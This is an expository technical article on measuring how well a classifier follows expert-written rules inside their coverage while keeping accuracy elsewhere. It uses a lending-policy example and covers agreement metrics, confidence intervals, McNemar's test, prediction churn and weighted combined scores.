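# Model-rule agreement and outside-coverage performance: measuring and managing the trade-off when a classifier is taught human rules

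## Rules, coverage and the two things asked of the model

A classifier is a computer program that learns from past examples, whose classes are known, to assign each new input to one of a fixed set of classes. Lenders use classifiers to sort loan applications into approvals and rejections, and insurers use them to sort claims. A classifier trained on old decisions keeps reproducing them after the policy behind them has changed. Someone who knows the new policy can write it down as a rule. The people who maintain the classifier then try to make it follow the rule on the cases it covers, while keeping it as accurate as before on all the others. Improving the classifier at one of these tasks can make it worse at the other.

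Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, gave the example that runs through this subject. A lender accepts any applicant who is over 30, earns more than 50,000 and holds a Master's degree. It trains a classifier on its historical decisions, and the classifier draws on many features besides those three. Then the lender lowers the age limit from 30 to 26. Nothing in the training data reflects the change, and the classifier may keep rejecting well-paid graduates aged 27 to 30. (The age limit is only an illustration: US credit regulation, in the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, restricts how a lender may take age into account. The CFPB is the federal consumer-finance regulator.)

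The lender could wait for new decisions to accumulate and retrain on those. How long that takes depends on what the label records. If the label is the loan officer's decision, it is available the same day, and the wait depends on how many people in the affected group apply. A lender with 2,000 applications a month, 1% of them from well-paid graduates aged 27 to 30, would collect 240 relevant cases in a year. If the label is whether the borrower repaid, the wait is much longer. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), which tests ways of monitoring a credit model on Lending Club loans, gives the delay as 12 to 36 months, compared with 30 to 180 days for fraud.

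Some labels never arrive, because when a model rejects a case, its outcome may stay unknown. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from late labels. The old age limit put many of the 27-to-30-year-olds in this position. A development sample for a credit model normally includes at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter with text from 2007 in the examination manual of the FDIC, a US bank regulator. The modeller has to infer how the rejected applicants would have behaved, because lending to them to find out would cost too much.

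Relabelling the old records by hand avoids the wait but takes a lot of work, because someone has to find the past applications that the new policy would have decided differently and change their labels. Active learning, in which an algorithm picks the cases most worth labelling, reduces this work, though Daly and colleagues point out that people may still have to label many cases before the model changes noticeably. More relabelling does not help where the records contain hardly any applicants of the relevant kind. Some organisations will also not want anyone to alter their historical data, which Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022) attribute in *FROTE* to concerns about data integrity.

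The new policy fits on one line, but it settles only a small part of what the classifier decides, and writing the rest as rules may be difficult. For example, the policy gives no answer for a 45-year-old without a degree who earns 40,000. The classifier's prediction for that applicant depends on many other features, and perhaps nobody at the lender can state their joint effect. Daly and colleagues argue that users can easily contribute a correction to a few key variables but may be unable to specify all the criteria, and that a rule set as accurate as the model may become too complex to read.

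Their own figures qualify the argument a little by showing that rules need not be inaccurate. Rule sets that an algorithm learned from the full data reached between 90 and 99 percent accuracy on four public datasets. People find it harder to write accurate rules themselves. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked 14 university participants to write decision rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease, with an accuracy indicator on the screen. Participants often struggled to reach satisfactory accuracy even after several rounds of editing, and help with choosing thresholds was one of their most frequent requests. The sample is small and the participants were not experts in lending or medicine. Still, a trained classifier removes the need for people to choose thresholds themselves.

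### Rules and what they cover

A rule is an if-then statement: if an input meets stated conditions, its label should be a given class. The "if" part is the clause. It is a conjunction, so all of its conditions must hold together, and each condition consists of a feature, a comparison and a value. The new loan policy reads:

IF age > 26 AND income > 50,000 AND education = Master's, THEN approve.

The coverage of a rule is the set of inputs that meet its clause. For a clause $s$ and a dataset $D$ of inputs $x$ with labels $y$, Alkan and colleagues write

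$$\text{cov}(s, D) = \{(x, y) \in D : x \text{ satisfies } s\},$$

and the coverage of several rules is the union of their separate coverages. An input in that union is covered, and every other input lies outside coverage. The test on the right-hand side involves only $x$. A lender can therefore tell whether an applicant is covered from the application form alone, before anyone knows what the correct decision is.

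The rule label of a covered input is the class that the rule assigns to it. This may differ from the label in the historical data. For example, a 28-year-old with an income of 62,000 and a Master's degree applied two years ago, and the lender rejected the application because of the age limit. The historical label is "reject", but the applicant meets all three conditions of the new rule, so the rule label is "approve".

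If the applicant were 45, with the same income and degree, the rule would still cover them, because it applies to everyone over 26 who meets the other two conditions. Both labels would then be "approve", because the policy change affects only those aged 27 to 30. With an income of 45,000, the applicant would fall outside coverage at any age and have no rule label, which is different from having a rule label of "reject". The classifier would decide such a case and may well approve it on other grounds.

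The loan rule is deterministic, which means it assigns one class with certainty. Alkan and colleagues also allow probabilistic rules, in which the "then" part is a distribution over classes, such as 80 percent "approve" and 20 percent "reject". A deterministic rule is easier for an expert, who only has to name a class. A probabilistic rule lets the expert express doubt and offers some protection when the expert is overconfident. It also changes what it means to follow the rule, because a classifier that outputs a single class for each applicant can match labels drawn from an 80/20 distribution at most 80 percent of the time on average, by always predicting "approve".

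### When rules conflict

Two rules conflict when some input could satisfy both clauses and the rules assign it different labels or distributions. Suppose a second expert at the lender adds a rule to reject any applicant who has missed three or more payments in the past year. A 28-year-old with a Master's degree, an income of 62,000 and four missed payments meets both clauses. Daly and colleagues assume that their rules contain no such conflicts. Alkan and colleagues also assume a conflict-free final rule set, but describe three ways to produce one.

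The lender can remove the intersection from both rules. The loan rule then applies only to applicants who do not meet the missed-payments clause, and the missed-payments rule only to those who do not meet the loan clause. Neither rule now covers our 28-year-old, so the classifier decides the case from what it learned under the old policy, including the old age limit. If the excluded clause has several conditions, its negation is an "or", so the lender also has to split the trimmed rule into several rules to keep each clause a plain conjunction.

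Mixing the distributions keeps the contested applicants covered. The lender writes a new rule that replaces the two original rules only where they overlap. Its distribution is the average of the original two, here half "approve" and half "reject", or a weighted average if one expert deserves more trust. An even mixture records the disagreement but doesn't resolve it, because either prediction will match half of the labels drawn from the new rule.

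Or the lender can ask the two experts to agree on the contested applicants. This takes up the experts' time, but it is the most direct way to find the right answer where the policy has one.

Conflicts become harder to avoid as the number of rules grows. For some of their datasets, Alkan and colleagues could not find a conflict-free set of 15 or 20 rules in a pool of 500. Overlaps were likely in that pool because they had made the rules by randomly altering ones that an algorithm had extracted from a model, and had kept only rules that each covered between 5 and 25 percent of the data. A few rules from experts who know one another's work should conflict less often.

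### Two demands, and why one accuracy figure cannot test them

With the conflicts gone, the lender wants the model to follow the rule wherever it applies, which Alkan and colleagues call model-rule agreement, and to stay accurate everywhere else, which they call outside-coverage performance. Either is trivial to achieve alone. A program that approves everybody agrees perfectly with the loan rule but is useless as a classifier. The unedited model, before any attempt to teach it the rule, keeps all of its accuracy outside coverage but still rejects the 28-year-olds.

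The two measures rest on an assumption by Alkan and colleagues that new cases will differ from the training data and that an expert understands how. The expert's rule therefore replaces the old labels as the standard of correctness inside coverage, while the old labels remain the standard outside it. If a recession has also changed who repays among applicants whom no rule covers, the old labels are out of date for them too, and good performance against those labels is weaker evidence that the model will predict new cases well.

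The usual check on a classifier is its accuracy on held-out historical cases, the share of old labels it predicts correctly. This figure is not enough to tell whether a model meets either demand. In an invented example, the new rule covers 100 of 1,000 past applicants. The lender approved 60 of them, all over 30, and rejected the other 40, all aged 27 to 30. The unedited model reproduces all 100 decisions and gets 810 of the remaining 900 right. One edited version follows the new rule perfectly and is otherwise unchanged. A second edited version has learned nothing of the rule and is worse than the unedited model on applicants outside coverage.

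| Model | Matches rule label (of 100 covered) | Correct outside coverage (of 900) | Accuracy on old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 60 | 810 | 91% |
| Edited, follows the rule | 100 | 810 | 87% |
| Edited, ignores the rule and does damage elsewhere | 60 | 770 | 87% |

The successful edit and the failed one both score four points below the unedited model. The successful edit loses those points because the test counts each of its 40 new approvals as an error, while the failed edit loses them through real errors. Anyone who chose among the three models by accuracy on the old labels would keep the unedited one, which does not apply the new policy.

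Fresh labels would remove the false errors, but a single average could still hide a loss in one group behind a gain in another. In *RuleEdit*, Lee and Teo studied a system that grades the movements of stroke patients, and found that gains on one case failed to carry over to the rest. Twenty-one health professionals and students used the system and could adjust the rules that fed into the grades. Previews of an edit's likely effects raised the performance gain on the patient in question from 11.5 to 36.4 percent, but performance could fall when Lee and Teo pooled the edits into one update for everyone. The study compares one patient with all patients rather than covered with uncovered inputs, but the problem is similar.

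### Where the problem came from

The problem in this form came from research on explaining classifiers. Several algorithms can describe a trained model's predictions with short if-then rules, and Daly and colleagues, then at IBM Research in Dublin, saw that a user who could read such a rule could also correct it. Their system shows the user a prediction and a rule that explains it. The user can add or delete a condition, change a value or a comparison, or replace the predicted class. To enter the new loan policy, the user finds the rule containing "age > 30" and changes the number. The user doesn't have to write the rest of the clause, because it already describes, at least roughly, what the model does. The system then applies the correction around the existing classifier, without retraining it.

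Alkan and colleagues, a group that overlapped with the first, turned this into a formal problem a year later. Given a conflict-free set of rules, a training dataset and an algorithm that trains a classifier from data, the task is to produce a new dataset such that a classifier trained on it does well on both demands. Their method, FROTE, does this by adding synthetic examples. The two demands do not depend on FROTE, so they can also be used to judge any other way of teaching a model a rule.

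AIMEE, short for AI Model Explorer and Editor, gave the approach an interface. Users edit rules, the tool relabels and adds to the training data to match, and after retraining users can inspect how the decision boundaries have moved (*AIMEE*, 2022). Its developers then ran two user studies with 23 participants in total, who interpreted the rules correctly (*AIMEE*, 2023). This is encouraging for rules as a medium for exploring and editing models, but it doesn't show whether people write good rules.

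Later work by Chen and colleagues gives some reason for caution on that point. Most of their 14 rule-writers preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate guideline rules. The team later tested its own editing system with 43 people and measured the edited model's accuracy both on data like its original training data and on data that followed the guideline the users had received.

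## Measuring agreement inside coverage and performance outside it

To measure the two demands separately, the lender divides its test cases into those the rules cover and those they don't. It scores the classifier against rule labels on the covered cases and against historical labels on the rest.

### Agreement with the rules

Let $T$ be a set of test cases that played no part in training, and let $M(x)$ be the class that the model predicts for input $x$. For a deterministic rule with clause $s_r$ and class $c_r$, model-rule agreement (MRA) is the share of covered test cases on which the model predicts $c_r$:

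$$\text{MRA}_r = \frac{1}{|\text{cov}(s_r, T)|} \sum_{(x,y) \in \text{cov}(s_r,T)} \mathbf{1}[M(x) = c_r].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The count doesn't depend on the historical label $y$, so the lender can measure agreement on last week's applications before anyone knows which borrowers will repay. For a probabilistic rule, the probability that the rule gives to the model's predicted class replaces the 1 or 0, so the best possible score under an 80/20 rule is 0.8.

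For a set of rules, the lender counts each covered case once and divides the number of matches by the number of covered cases. If no two coverages overlap, this equals the average of the per-rule figures, weighted by how many cases each rule covers:

$$\text{MRA} = \frac{\sum_r |\text{cov}(s_r,T)|\;\text{MRA}_r}{\sum_r |\text{cov}(s_r,T)|}.$$

The pooled figure can hide a rule that the model has barely learned. Suppose three rules cover 80, 15 and 5 test applications, and the model agrees with them on 79, 15 and 1. Pooled agreement is 95 percent, although the model disagrees with the smallest rule on four of its five applications. The plain average of the three per-rule figures is 73 percent, which makes the failure visible but gives five applications as much influence as eighty. It is safer to report the per-rule figures and their counts next to the pooled one. None of these figures measures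 whether a rule is right, and high agreement with a mistaken rule is not a good result.

Alkan and colleagues leave some doubt about whether agreement should be conditional on coverage, as it is in the formulas above. The objective that FROTE tries to minimise is

$$J = \sum_r \Pr(X \in \text{cov}(s_r))\; \mathbb{E}[L_1 \mid X \in \text{cov}(s_r)] + \Pr(X \notin \text{cov}(\mathcal{F}))\; \mathbb{E}[L_2 \mid X \notin \text{cov}(\mathcal{F})],$$

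where $\mathcal{F}$ is the rule set. $L_1$ is a loss, for example 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, that compares predictions with rule labels, and $L_2$ is a loss that compares them with ordinary labels. They define model-rule agreement as one minus the first term. On a literal reading, that term includes the probability that a rule covers the input. If a rule covers 100 of 1,000 applications and the model disagrees with it on 60, agreement comes out as 1 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.94. The conditional formula gives 0.40.

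Their results and their explanation of the name, as the probability that prediction and rule label agree, both fit the conditional version better. With logistic regression on a dataset of wine ratings, FROTE raised agreement by 0.354 on average and lowered the F1 score outside coverage by 0.023, while a total that weights the two by coverage rose by only 0.056. If the agreement figure already included the coverage probability, the total would have risen by about 0.33. The conditional version is also more useful, because on the literal reading a model that completely ignores a rule covering 1 percent of applicants would still score 0.99.

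### Accuracy and F1 outside coverage

Outside coverage the historical label returns as the standard. Accuracy there is

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{|T \setminus \text{cov}(\mathcal{F},T)|} \sum_{(x,y) \in T \setminus \text{cov}(\mathcal{F},T)} \mathbf{1}[M(x) = y],$$

where $T \setminus \text{cov}(\mathcal{F},T)$ is the test set without its covered cases. This measure does need labels, so the waiting times for loan outcomes still apply to it.

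Accuracy is a poor guide when one class is rare. If a lender should reject 95 percent of the applicants outside coverage, a model that rejects everyone is 95 percent accurate. The F1 score guards against this by concentrating on one class, here "approve". Precision is the share of the model's approvals that are correct, recall is the share of deserving applicants whom the model approves, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

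$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

$TP$ counts correct approvals, $FP$ wrongful approvals and $FN$ wrongful rejections. The model that rejects everyone has no correct approvals, so its F1 score is 0.

With more than two classes, a single F1 score is an average of the scores for each class. A macro average gives every class equal influence, while a weighted average gives common classes more. Alkan and colleagues measure outside-coverage performance with F1, and five of their eight datasets have three or more classes, but they don't state which average they took. Failing on a rare class lowers a macro average much more than a weighted one, so a fall of 0.02 could mean different things depending on the average used.

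### Splitting the data by coverage

Alkan and colleagues divided each dataset by coverage before splitting it into training and test data, because an ordinary random split gives little control over how many covered cases end up in training. They put a random 80 percent of the outside-coverage records into the training set and the other 20 percent into the test set. They call the share of covered records used for training the training coverage fraction, and they tried seven values from 0 to 0.4. The remaining covered records went into the test set.

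In a set of 5,000 loan records, a rule might cover 500. The 4,500 records outside coverage divide into 3,600 for training and 900 for testing. If the fraction of covered records used for training is 0.2, 100 of them join the training set and 400 join the test set. If the fraction is 0, all 500 join the test set, and the model trains on no real examples of the cases the rule covers.

The fraction of 0 tests what happens when a new rule concerns a kind of case missing from the records. There are then no records to relabel, so the model can learn about the rule only from the rule itself, for example through synthetic applicants that meet its clause.

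This is harsher than our lender's situation. The lender's records contain many covered applicants over 30 who were approved under the old policy, and a fraction of 0 would remove them too. To match its situation more closely, the lender could withhold only the covered applicants aged 27 to 30 from training.

The split also changes the share of covered cases in the test set. In the example, the rule covers 10 percent of all records, but 36 percent of the test set at a fraction of 0 and 31 percent at a fraction of 0.2. This doesn't distort either measure, because the lender computes each within its own group, but it does affect any single score that weights the two measures by that share.

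Alkan and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 30 to 50 times for each setting, drawing new rules and a new split every time. Their results therefore don't depend on a single rule, but their standard deviations are harder to interpret. On the wine data, agreement rose by 0.354 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.309. Much of that spread may come from differences between rule sets, so it isn't an error bar for any one rule. A lender with a single rule needs an uncertainty estimate for that rule.

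It also needs test cases that had no influence on the choice of edit. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured the difference this can make in a related setting, where one language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions that another follows. Across 17 rewritten sets of instructions, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the questions used to choose the rewrites, but by 5.2 points on held-out questions. A lender that tries twenty edits and picks the one with the best test score should expect that score to overstate the improvement in a similar way, and can get a fairer estimate by testing the chosen edit again on fresh cases.

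### A worked example with 1,000 applications

Suppose the lender sets aside 1,000 test applications, and the loan rule covers 100 of them. The unedited model agrees with the rule on 40 of those 100 and classifies 810 of the other 900 correctly. One edit (edit A) produces a model that agrees with the rule on 95 of the 100 and classifies 783 of the 900 correctly.

| Model | Model-rule agreement | Accuracy outside coverage |
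|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 40 of 100 (40%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Edit A | 95 of 100 (95%) | 783 of 900 (87%) |

Agreement has risen by 55 percentage points, and accuracy outside coverage has fallen by 3 points. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how much weight the lender gives each measure. Before deciding, the lender should know how much of each change could be due to chance.

The 95 percent agreement rests on only 100 applications. A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range of true agreement rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The textbook version adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 90.7 to 99.3 percent here, but it works badly for small samples and for rates close to 0 or 1. If the model had agreed on all 100, the textbook interval would run from 100 to 100 percent, as though no doubt remained. The Wilson interval behaves better. For an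 observed share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.95$ and $n = 100$, the interval is (0.969 ± 0.047) / 1.038, or about 89 to 98 percent. The edited model may therefore disagree with the rule on anywhere from one in fifty to one in nine covered applicants. If it agrees on all 100, the interval is 96 to 100 percent.

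Smaller samples give much wider intervals. At the rate assumed earlier, the lender sees only 20 well-paid graduates aged 27 to 30 in a month. If the model follows the rule for 19 of them, the Wilson interval is 76 to 99 percent, compared with 93 to 96 percent for 950 out of 1,000. Measuring agreement doesn't require historical labels, so a lender can easily narrow the interval by running the model on every recent application that the rule covers.

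The figures outside coverage need a paired comparison, because the two models judged the same 900 applications and made the same prediction on most of them. Separate Wilson intervals don't account for this. The intervals for 810 and 783 out of 900 are 88 to 92 percent and 85 to 89 percent, but their overlap doesn't show that the loss could easily be chance. Suppose the results pair up as follows.

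| | Edit A right | Edit A wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model right | 774 | 36 |
| Unedited model wrong | 9 | 81 |

Both models got the same 774 applications right and the same 81 wrong, so only the other 45 help to decide which model is better. If the edit had made the model neither better nor worse, those 45 should divide roughly evenly between gains and losses, but there were 9 gains and 36 losses.

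McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how surprising that is. Its statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, here $(36-9)^2/(36+9) = 16.2$. Chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in a thousand tests. A test that treated the two sets of 900 predictions as separate samples would give a corresponding probability of about 0.046, much weaker evidence for the same loss.

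The paired result also depends on how many predictions changed. If the edit had broken 87 correct predictions and repaired 60, the net loss would still be 27, but the statistic would fall to 5.0 and the probability would rise to about 0.026.

The F1 score depends on the direction of the changes. Suppose the lender should have approved 300 of the 900 applicants. The unedited model approves 255 of them and wrongly approves 45 others, for an F1 score of 0.85. All 45 changes under edit A are from "reject" to "approve". Nine of these correct an earlier mistake, so the edited model approves 264 of the 300, but it wrongly approves 81 others. Its F1 score is 0.82. Edit A has made the model approve somewhat too many applicants outside the rule's coverage, which the lender can't see from accuracy alone.

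### Changed predictions behind steady accuracy

Edit A lowers the accuracy figure, but another edit might break 45 of the unedited model's correct predictions and repair 45 of its mistakes. Accuracy outside coverage would stay at 90 percent, even though one applicant in ten would receive a different decision. McNemar's test would not detect the change either, because it compares the number of losses with the number of gains, which are equal here.

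The share of predictions that change is called prediction churn. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), in *Launch and Iterate*, introduced it to compare successive versions of a model. For classifiers $f_1$ and $f_2$,

$$C(f_1, f_2) = \Pr[f_1(X) \neq f_2(X)].$$

On a finite sample, churn is the number of changed predictions divided by the number of cases, as in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024). Calculating it requires no labels, so a lender can measure it on any set of recent applications. The lender wants predictions to change inside coverage, so it should calculate churn only on the cases outside. Edit A changes 45 of those 900 predictions, which is a churn of 5 percent.

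The accuracies of two classifiers only loosely limit the churn between them. In an example from Cormier and colleagues, a classifier with 91 percent accuracy replaces one with 90 percent. Churn can be as low as 1 percent, if the new classifier keeps every correct answer and corrects another 1 percent of cases, or as high as 19 percent, if the two never err on the same case. Lower churn makes an improvement easier to prove. With 1 percent churn, labels for 10 of the changed cases are enough to establish that the new classifier is better, but with 19 percent, it takes almost 1,000.

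The same arithmetic limits what a lender can learn about a small amount of spillover. Cormier and colleagues calculate that with 10 changed cases, at least 9 must be improvements for the result to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. With 100 changed cases, at least 59 must be improvements, and with 1,000, at least 527. If an edit changes 1 percent of predictions outside coverage, a test set of 900 cases from that region will contain about 9 changed predictions. To judge that edit, the lender could run both models on a much larger set of unlabelled applications and label those where the predictions differ.

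Churn doesn't distinguish repairs from damage. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, gave the damage a name of its own. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. The negative flip rate over $N$ cases is

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[M_{\text{new}}(x_i) \neq y_i \text{ and } M_{\text{old}}(x_i) = y_i].$$

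A positive flip is the reverse, and the change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. Outside coverage, edit A has a negative flip rate of 4 percent and a positive flip rate of 1 percent, which accounts for the 3-point loss. Churn is the sum of the two rates when there are two classes, but it can be larger when there are more, because a prediction can change from one wrong class to another. Mitra and Mahmud use "churn" for the sum alone, so their figures may not be comparable with those that also count changes between wrong classes.

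Yan and colleagues point out that copying the old model brings the negative flip rate to zero, but a copy is useless to someone who wants a more accurate image classifier. For a rule edit, matching the old model outside coverage would be a good result, because the lender only needs the model to stay as accurate there as it was. The lender can therefore use the unedited model's predictions as a reasonable target outside coverage.

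Some churn appears even when nobody teaches the model anything new. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Both were 78.3 percent accurate but disagreed on 10.4 percent of the test images. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, instead trained models on random samples drawn with replacement from the same training set. On nine chemistry datasets, two such models differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, while 8.0 to 21.8 percent of their predicted classes differed.

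These datasets are small, with 304 to 4,658 training examples, and resampling changes the data more than a typical edit would, so the percentages won't carry over to a lender with a million records. But they do show that some churn after retraining would have happened without the rule and so isn't spillover. To estimate how much, the lender can retrain the unedited model several times on the original data, using the same procedure, and measure how much those versions differ from one another outside coverage. Only churn beyond that level is evidence that the rule had an effect. An edit that only overrides some of the trained model's outputs needs no such baseline, provided the model always gives the same output for the same input.

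Language models often give different answers when asked the same question again, which adds another source of apparent change. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) examined two updates of language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Both updates raised overall accuracy, but 21 and 28 percent of benchmark items changed reliably, generally with some improving and others getting worse. Asking each question only once missed 42 percent of those items, so the study recommends collecting at least three answers per question and reporting churn alongside accuracy.

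Comparing both models' predictions case by case is still the dependable way for a lender to find which cases flip. Predicting the flips could save effort, and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for easily computed warning signs in language models' behaviour, including how far an update shifts the model's output on a given question. As the title indicates, none of them works everywhere.

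### Test items matched to the edit

A random sample of covered cases can make an edit look better than it is. Suppose 90 of 100 covered applicants are over 30. The unedited model already approves all of them under the old policy, so an edit that changes nothing scores 90 percent agreement. Only the ten applicants aged 27 to 30 show whether the model has learned the new rule. Similarly, a random sample from outside coverage may include few people who just miss one of the rule's conditions, such as a 25-year-old with the right income and degree.

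The alternative is to write test items for the edit, including targets, whose correct label changes when the rule changes, and controls, which resemble the targets but should keep their label. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier this way in *Jev-Guard*. The classifier receives a written policy in its input and checks an AI agent's proposed actions, such as sending an email, against that policy. To edit a rule, the researchers changed the policy's wording and left the trained model unchanged.

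The rules covered five areas: message recipients, review before publication, data storage location, data retention time, and authorisation for security work. Each area had six targets and six controls. In one target, an agent wants to send a public announcement to a partner company. The original policy allows this, but the edited policy restricts such announcements to recipients inside the company, so the correct label changes from "compliant" to "violation". In the control, the same announcement goes to someone inside the company and is compliant under both versions.

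The classifier has two output heads, which are separate final layers that make different predictions from the same input. One labels the input "compliant" or "violation", and the other labels it "safe" or "unsafe".

| Output head | Targets right | Controls right |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant or violation | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Safe or unsafe | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The second head got 54 of the 60 items right and the first got 51, but overall accuracy doesn't show that the two fail in opposite ways. The first head left every control correct but missed nine of the changes. Six of those misses came from one rule, which cut the longest permitted storage time from 90 days to 30; the head still labelled 90-day storage "compliant" in all six targets. The other three concerned security work. For this head, Hu and colleagues counted a target as correct only if the head labelled it correctly both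 before and after the edit, since a head that always answered "violation" would otherwise get full marks on targets like these.

The second head followed every change, but it labelled six permitted actions "unsafe". All six involved storing data for 14 days, which both versions of the policy allow. The head had given the same wrong answer before the edit, so these errors aren't negative flips as Yan and colleagues define them. Someone who saw only the results after the edit might mistake them for spillover, so controls need to be compared with the earlier predictions just as much as targets do.

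The 30 targets also provide less evidence than 30 independent items would, because targets under the same rule tend to succeed or fail together. The first head got all six targets right for three of the rules, three of six for another, and none for the last, so there are only five independent pieces of evidence. A Wilson interval for 21 out of 30 runs from 52 to 83 percent, but it assumes that the items are independent. When Hu and colleagues allowed for the grouping by rule, their interval widened to 30 to 100 percent. The lender with three rules faces the same problem if it treats 100 covered applicants as 100 independent tests of whether an editing method works on rules in general.

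To test its own rule, the lender could take a real applicant aged 28 with a Master's degree and an income of 62,000 as a target, then lower the age to 25 to make a control. A few dozen such pairs would quickly show whether the model has learned where the new boundary lies. They can't show how often the model will be wrong in a normal month, because they don't reflect the usual mix of applicants. To estimate that rate, the lender still needs the random sample, with covered and outside cases counted separately.

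## Combining the two measures into one score

A lender choosing between two edits may want a single score to rank them, and an algorithm that edits a model step by step needs one to decide whether the last step helped. Alkan and colleagues define such a score, the objective $J$, which FROTE minimises.

Let $p_r$ be the probability that rule $r$ covers an input, and $p_0$ the probability that no rule does. With losses of 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, the objective weights the rate of disagreement with each rule, and the error rate outside coverage, by these probabilities:

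$$J = \sum_r p_r\,(1 - \text{MRA}_r) + p_0\,(1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{out}}).$$

For edit A in the example with 1,000 applications, $J = 0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.13 = 0.122$.

If no two coverages overlap, every input falls under exactly one rule or under none, and the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting $J$ from 1 then leaves a weighted average:

$$1 - J = \sum_r p_r\,\text{MRA}_r + p_0\,\text{Acc}_{\text{out}}.$$

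For edit A this is 0.878, which equals (95 + 783) / 1,000, the share of all applications that the model decides as the lender wants. The lender would get the same figure by replacing the historical labels of covered applications with rule labels and then calculating ordinary accuracy.

When rules overlap, the formula counts the inputs they share twice. Two rules that each cover 10 percent of inputs and share 4 percent would give weights of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.84, which add up to 1.04 instead of 1. Alkan and colleagues avoid this by resolving conflicts and then merging any rules that overlap without conflicting.

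Their results use the F1 score instead of accuracy outside coverage. The combined score is still an average of two numbers between 0 and 1, but it is no longer a share of applications, and errors no longer all lower it by the same amount. Starting from the unedited model, one more wrongful approval lowers the F1 score by 0.0014 and one more wrongful rejection by 0.0019, while either lowers accuracy by 0.0011. Edit A's combined score drops from 0.878 to 0.832 when F1 replaces accuracy, even though its predictions are the same. Combined scores that use F1 are therefore not comparable with those that use accuracy.

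### Two weightings, two winners

Suppose the lender tries a second, more cautious edit (edit B). The edited model agrees with the rule on 70 of the 100 covered applications and gets 810 of the other 900 right, as many as the unedited model.

| Model | Agreement (change) | Accuracy outside coverage (change) | Score with coverage weights (0.1 and 0.9) | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
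| Unedited | 40% | 90% | 0.850 | 0.65 |
| Edit A | 95% (+55 points) | 87% (−3 points) | 0.878 | 0.91 |
| Edit B | 70% (+30 points) | 90% (0) | 0.880 | 0.80 |

B scores higher under coverage weights, but only by two applications in a thousand, which is far too few to show on one test set that it is better. A scores higher under equal weights, by a large margin.

FROTE adds synthetic examples in batches, retrains the model after each batch, and keeps the batch only if the combined score improves. That score gives agreement and F1 equal weight. Alkan and colleagues chose equal weights because the test set's coverage is not known in advance and may differ from coverage in the training data. When they report results, they weight agreement by the share of test cases the rules cover and F1 by the share they don't.

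Their way of splitting the data makes covered records much rarer in the training set than in the test set. In the earlier example with 5,000 records, using a fifth of the covered ones for training makes them 2.7 percent of the training set but 31 percent of the test set. If none go into training, weights taken from the original training set would give agreement no influence. This is a good reason to avoid training-set weights, but it doesn't explain why the weight should be one half. FROTE can also accept a batch that lowers the reported score, because it accepts batches using equal weights while the reported score uses coverage weights. If one batch moved a model from B's results to A's, the equal-weight score would rise from 0.80 to 0.91, but the score with coverage weights would fall from 0.880 to 0.878.

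### What the weight stands for

The choice of weight fixes how many errors outside coverage the lender will accept in exchange for one more covered application decided by the rule. Let $w$ be the weight on agreement, $n_c$ the number of covered cases and $n_o$ the number outside. One more act of compliance raises the score by $w/n_c$, and one more error outside lowers it by $(1-w)/n_o$. The two cancel out when the number of errors per act of compliance is

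$$k = \frac{w}{1-w} \cdot \frac{n_o}{n_c}.$$

With coverage weights, $k$ is 1. With equal weights it is 9 in this example, because nine times as many applications fall outside coverage as inside. Going from edit B to edit A gains 25 acts of compliance and adds 27 errors, so A is better if one act of compliance is worth more than 27/25, or 1.08, errors. That threshold corresponds to an agreement weight of about 0.107, just above the coverage weight of 0.1.

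Equal weights make compliance more valuable the rarer the covered cases are. For a rule that covers 1 percent of applicants, equal weights allow up to 99 wrong decisions elsewhere for each additional applicant treated according to the rule. A lender might accept this if the rule were a legal duty, but probably not if it were a marketing policy. It is easier to decide on $k$ directly and calculate the weight from it, as $w = k n_c / (k n_c + n_o)$. If the lender thinks compliance is worth three errors, the weight on agreement is 0.25, and A wins 0.89 to 0.85.

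Coverage weights can also mislead if they come from an artificial test set. In the 5,000-record example, keeping all covered records out of training gives agreement a weight of 0.36. Edit A would then beat edit B by 0.90 to 0.83, even though both models behave as before and the rule still covers only a tenth of real applicants. This split in effect counts each case of following the rule five times. The lender can avoid this by measuring coverage on recent applications.

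### What a combined score can hide

When a rule covers few cases, a coverage-weighted score barely drops even if the model never follows the rule. Suppose a rule covers 10 of 1,000 applications and the model gets 90 percent of the rest right. The score is 0.901 if the model always follows the rule and 0.891 if it never does. An improvement of about one percentage point outside coverage would make up for ignoring the rule.

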